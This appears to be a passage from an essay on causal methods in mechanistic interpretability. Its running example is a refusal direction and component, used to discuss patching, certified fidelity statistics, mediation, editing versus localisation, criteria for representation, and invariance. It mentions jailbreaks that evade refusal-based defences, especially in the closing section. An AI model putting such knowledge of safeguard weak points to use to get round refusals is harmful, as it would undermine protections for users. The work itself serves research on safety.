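| The activation represents the concept | c records that the request is harmful | M1 to M4 for the concept, so the change must not be fat-handed | Probes, control concepts and corrections of the model's errors |
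| This is the mechanism | The model refuses by computing c and then reading it | M1 to M4 for every step, and a simplified model that is modular | Intervene on each step and on several at once, and look for other routes |
| The result holds on new inputs | Adding r also produces refusals on new jailbreaks | Invariance across prompts | Try kinds of prompt that played no part in finding r |

The order is approximate, because researchers can make a claim about new inputs at any level. For example, an engineer may have good evidence that adding r works on new prompts without having any evidence about what r represents.

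### One prompt and many prompts

On one prompt, a claim that a change altered the output takes two runs, with and without the change. This already answers a counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable, but for raw activations I think this is too pessimistic, because the second run shows what would have happened. (If the outcome is a sampled reply instead of a probability, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.)

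Pessimism about causal claims is justified when the claims are about concepts. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" does not specify an activation. The answer depends on which activations count as recognising harm, and on what stays fixed when the model recognises it.

Running each prompt twice also reveals effects that can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 borderline requests both before and after a researcher removes the component along r. If the two refusal rates came from separate groups of requests, they would be compatible with no effect on any request, but also with an effect on every request, where 50 refusals became answers and 50 answers became refusals. Running the same 100 requests both ways lets the researcher count the changes.

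The result is exact for those 100 requests but only an estimate of the rate among all requests of that kind. To generalize, the researcher needs statistics as well as a good intervention.

### A statistical guarantee for averages

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Amir Asiaee, July 2026) provides such statistics. A researcher first states which populations of inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers. If the log-odds of refusal are −4 on a harmless request and 6 on a harmful one, and patching the harmless run raises them to 1, the score is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5.

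The bound that requires 738 pairs holds only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's intervals let researchers check after every run and stop at any time, because with probability at least 95%, the intervals at all sample sizes contain the true average.

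One construction divides the 5% error allowance, δ, among all possible sample sizes and gives size n the share 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. This allows constant checking but widens the interval. After 2,000 pairs, it extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for a fixed sample size.

A second construction usually gives a much tighter interval. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that m is wrong. Each new score multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of the values of m against which the gambler has not reached 20 units. When scores vary little, the gambler rules out wrong values quickly.

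The guarantee requires that the researcher draw inputs independently from the stated population and that scores stay within a fixed range. The researcher can still concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided that they set the sampling probabilities before seeing each score and reweight the results to match the original population. A researcher who scans many components and reports the best one needs a further correction. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the simplest correction splits a 5% error allowance evenly, leaving about 0.035% per head.

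Asiaee tested the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. He built simplified versions of it and swapped some of their internal values between images. When he swapped each value with probability 0.1, the best version agreed with the original network on 99.0% of runs, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When he raised the probability to 0.5, the same version agreed on only 68.9% of runs, and none of the versions reached 90%. Fidelity therefore depends on the interventions used, as a circuit's faithfulness score does.

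One experiment on GPT-2 small restored sets of 3 to 13 heads from the clean run on the "Mary and John" sentences. After 2,000 pairs, the betting interval extended only about 0.005 on either side of the estimated score. Three heads recovered 0.964 of the behaviour and thirteen recovered 0.972, so even a precise score barely distinguishes a small circuit from one four times its size. The score also doesn't show overshooting, because any recovery above 1 counts as 1.

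In simulations with repeated checking, the wider intervals always contained the true value. The betting intervals contained it in 93.0% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting. The paper describes this coverage as at or above the nominal level, though 93.0% would be below the 95% level used in its main experiments.

Asiaee notes that the method solves a problem of estimation, not identification. It can certify that patching c recovers at least half of the refusal behaviour on a stated population of requests, but not that c represents harm.

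### Mediation

A component c mediates refusal if a harmful request changes c and that change leads to the refusal. Take the requests "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" and "How do I pick the lock on my own door?" Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6 for the first and −4 for the second. Suppose also that copying c from the "own door" run into the "neighbour's door" run lowers the log-odds from 6 to 4, and that copying it the other way raises them from −4 to 1. Then c accounts for 2 points of the 10-point difference in the "neighbour's door" run and 5 points in the "own door" run.

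Both results are needed because neither implies the other. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often show that changing a component is sufficient to change a behaviour and then call the component necessary, although other components might have the same effect. Adding a large multiple of r until the model refuses likewise doesn't show that r is necessary for refusal, and it may also push c further than any real request does.

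### Why the best place to edit may be somewhere else

Successfully editing a model at a component thought to mediate a behaviour does not show that the component is necessary for that behaviour, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the localisation is stronger. Many researchers have treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place, a practice that Hase and colleagues (2023) questioned for these reasons in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

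Hase and colleagues examined causal tracing, a form of patching used to locate facts in a model. Researchers add noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer recall the fact. They then restore the clean activation at one site at a time and measure how far this restores the right answer. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) summarises their finding that the tracing scores for individual facts need not predict which layer gives the most successful edit.

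Later findings are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Inaccurate tracing probably doesn't explain the weak correlation, because two other localisation methods agreed closely with it in both models. *Where Identity Lives* reports that located MLP layers were important for making a model of images and text forget particular people while forgetting little else. But those layers were chosen using tests on the weights as well as causal tracing.

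Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give reason to doubt that a successful edit at particular heads shows that those heads encode truthfulness. They used probes to find the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a difference of means at these heads made the model more truthful, and the same method at 16 random heads did much worse. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the edits at random heads were often as good as those at the located heads, and about as good as training the model without restricting the edit to a few heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective, and none of the five had scored well on the probes.

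Their edits were less local than they sound. The trained edit writes to the output only through the chosen heads, but its strength on each token depends on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truthfulness from the other heads. The inference they criticise still fails, because a successful edit shows only where a change can be made, not where the model kept the information.

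An interventionist would expect that tracing may not show where editing will work. For example, suppose a model's output is y = h₁ + h₂, where a positive y means "Paris" and a negative y means "Rome". On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0. Adding noise to the subject makes both 0.

| Site | Effect of restoring the clean value | y after subtracting 8 at the site in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
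| h₁ | +4 | −4 |
| h₂ | 0 | −4 |

Tracing correctly attributes the answer y to h₁, but editing h₂ changes y just as well. By Woodward's definition, h₂ is a cause of y, although its actual value on this prompt made no difference. Tracing compares two values that the model itself produces, whereas an editor can choose any value.

The two methods also intervene on different variables. Tracing changes an activation on one run, while an edit to the weights changes every later run. Researchers judge the edit partly by whether it holds for paraphrases and leaves other facts intact. A site could clearly carry a fact and still be a bad place to edit because the model also uses its weights for many other facts.

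### When an activation represents something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input. The criteria come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding treats them as elements that many theories share, not as a strict definition.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
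- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong on some input.

The last criterion is there because people usually want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. If a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a natural explanation is that it misclassified a harmless request as harmful. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent harm incorrectly.

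Patching cannot test Information, which concerns how activations vary across many inputs. Harding's test is a probe that predicts the property on held-out data.

Patching can test Use, given some assumptions. Harding's ideal experiment makes the property harder for every plausible probe to read and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Copying an activation from a prompt that differs only in the property comes close to this, but Harding raises two problems. Such pairs are hard to find outside simple settings, and the researcher has to assume that the model represents the property correctly on the source prompt and represents every other property the same way on both prompts. A correct answer on the source prompt makes this assumption plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

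Patching is a poor test of Misrepresentation, the claim that the model would have answered the Python question if it had represented the request correctly. Copying c from "How do I stop a Python process?" shows what happens when the model represents the request as it represented a different one. Harding would instead move the activation until probes classify it as harmless, hold the outputs of probes for other properties steady, and check whether the answer improves. The same approach applies to a jailbreak, where the model answered a request it should have refused. Many changes to the activation would have produced a refusal, including one that makes the model refuse everything. A refusal supports the explanation that the model misread the request only if the change corrected the model's representation of harm and little else.

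It is also unclear what r represents. The refused requests were harmful and the model was about to refuse them, so r could stand for harmfulness or for the upcoming refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle, here the direction r, from its content, the condition it stands for. Evidence about the vehicle is not evidence about the content. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about learned features. If two properties always vary together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

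A researcher could try a different task, describing a harmless request to the model and asking "Is this request harmful? Answer yes or no." If r records harm, adding r should turn "no" into "yes". If r records only a decision to refuse, the model should decline to answer or still answer "no".

Criteria like Harding's have already changed some experiments. According to Williams and colleagues, early work on lie detection used probes that could read the truth of a statement from a model's activations, and treated this as evidence of what the model believes. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state has to drive behaviour to count as a belief. Researchers responded by building better datasets and intervening on the states that the probes read.

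### The mechanism

A rule such as "refuse if the request contains a banned word" might match a model's refusals on every test prompt even though the model does not check for banned words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would call the rule behaviourally faithful because it gives the same outputs. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" only if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of data.

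Their definition improves on matching outputs, but it compares activations on ordinary runs. An interventionist needs the steps to match under interventions too, because an explanation could match on every ordinary run and still omit a backup component. For refusal, researchers would have to show what writes c, what reads it, and what happens when they change each of these, separately and together. They would also have to check that the effect does not run through a dormant pathway.

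The word "the" in "the refusal mechanism" may imply that the model has no other route to refusal. Researchers can test this by removing r at every layer and position and counting the refusals that remain. If the model still refuses a third of harmful requests, it has another route.

"The" may also mean that the explanation is the only correct one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of the structure it learned. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They compare a network to an organism, which biologists can study as organs, cells or molecules, and they would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The XOR network, with its thousands of valid explanations, supports their view. Researchers can therefore reasonably aim to show that an account of refusal is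 complete, but patching gives them little reason to call it unique.

### New inputs, invariance and specificity

Joshi and colleagues list several kinds of result that failed on new inputs. Model edits reverted when somebody rephrased the question, steering vectors behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar data, and probes stopped working when the data changed. They suggest using the theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another.

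The simplest case is a change in the proportions of different types of request. Suppose adding r makes a model refuse 90% of direct harmful requests and 60% of those disguised as role-play. If 80% of requests are direct, the overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If only 30% of a new group's requests are direct, the same calculation gives 69%, without a new experiment. This works only if the rate within each type stays the same. The earlier results don't determine how the model will respond to a new type of jailbreak.

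A causal claim can be true but of limited use, and Woodward uses two measures of how good one is. The first is invariance, also called stability. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, a letter of recommendation gets someone a job in another city, where they meet a partner and have children who would not otherwise have existed. The letter caused the children to exist, but almost any change in circumstances would have broken the connection. A shot through the heart, by contrast, causes death under nearly all circumstances. "Adding r causes refusal" is true if adding r works on a single prompt, but it is a far better claim if it also holds in other languages, in long conversations and at a wide range of strengths.

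The second measure is specificity. In one of its two senses, a cause is specific if its different values produce different values of the effect. Woodward contrasts a radio's tuning dial, which selects among many stations, with its power switch, which only determines whether there is any sound. The refusal direction is like the switch, which controls at most 1 bit of information about the outcome. The curve of weekday activations in Llama is more like the dial, since moving along it can select any of seven answers, which is up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits.

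A cause is specific in the other sense if it affects little else. Scrambling an entire layer stops a model from refusing because it stops the model from saying anything coherent. If the researcher detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", the gibberish counts as a success. The scrambled layer is a cause of refusal on an interventionist definition, but it isn't a specific one. Researchers can measure this specificity directly with control concepts. After removing r, they can check whether the model still answers harmless questions as accurately and fluently as before.

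An intervention can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. A large, crude intervention may work on almost every prompt because it damages so much, while a narrow one may change only refusal but work on fewer prompts. Which is better depends on the researcher's purpose.

### Is control enough?

Some researchers want only control, and think that interpretability should aim for it directly. In the pragmatic view that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others (2025), researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. Part of the motivation is that internal scores, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, reveal little about what a model has learned. Practical successes also support this view. Concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program have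 helped grandmasters improve, and steering can produce refusals although nobody fully understands how models refuse.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in task is informative only if the task rules out explanations that would succeed on it but fail at the real goal. For example, if r tracks the topic of weapons instead of harm, it will work on a test set full of requests about weapons and fail on a request for help with fraud. They cite cases where probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed, and argue that the original data did not determine which features should generalise. Someone who had recognised this could have predicted the failure.

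I think this answer is right, but it does not fully refute the pragmatists. They can add requests about fraud to the test set, and interventionists would not object, because varied tests are how one establishes invariance. Interventionism began with the idea that causes are means of bringing about their effects, and finding a reliable means of control is itself a causal discovery. Guarantees that a method has found the true variables also rest on assumptions about how the data vary, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether these assumptions hold in practice.

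The disagreement matters most when researchers cannot test on inputs like those the model will later receive. For a tone or style setting, future requests will resemble current ones, so good results on varied tests are probably enough. But people who write jailbreaks look for inputs the tests left out. A defence based on r would be safer if researchers knew which other routes to compliance exist and what makes a harmful request fail to raise c, and tests of control on past jailbreaks do not show either.
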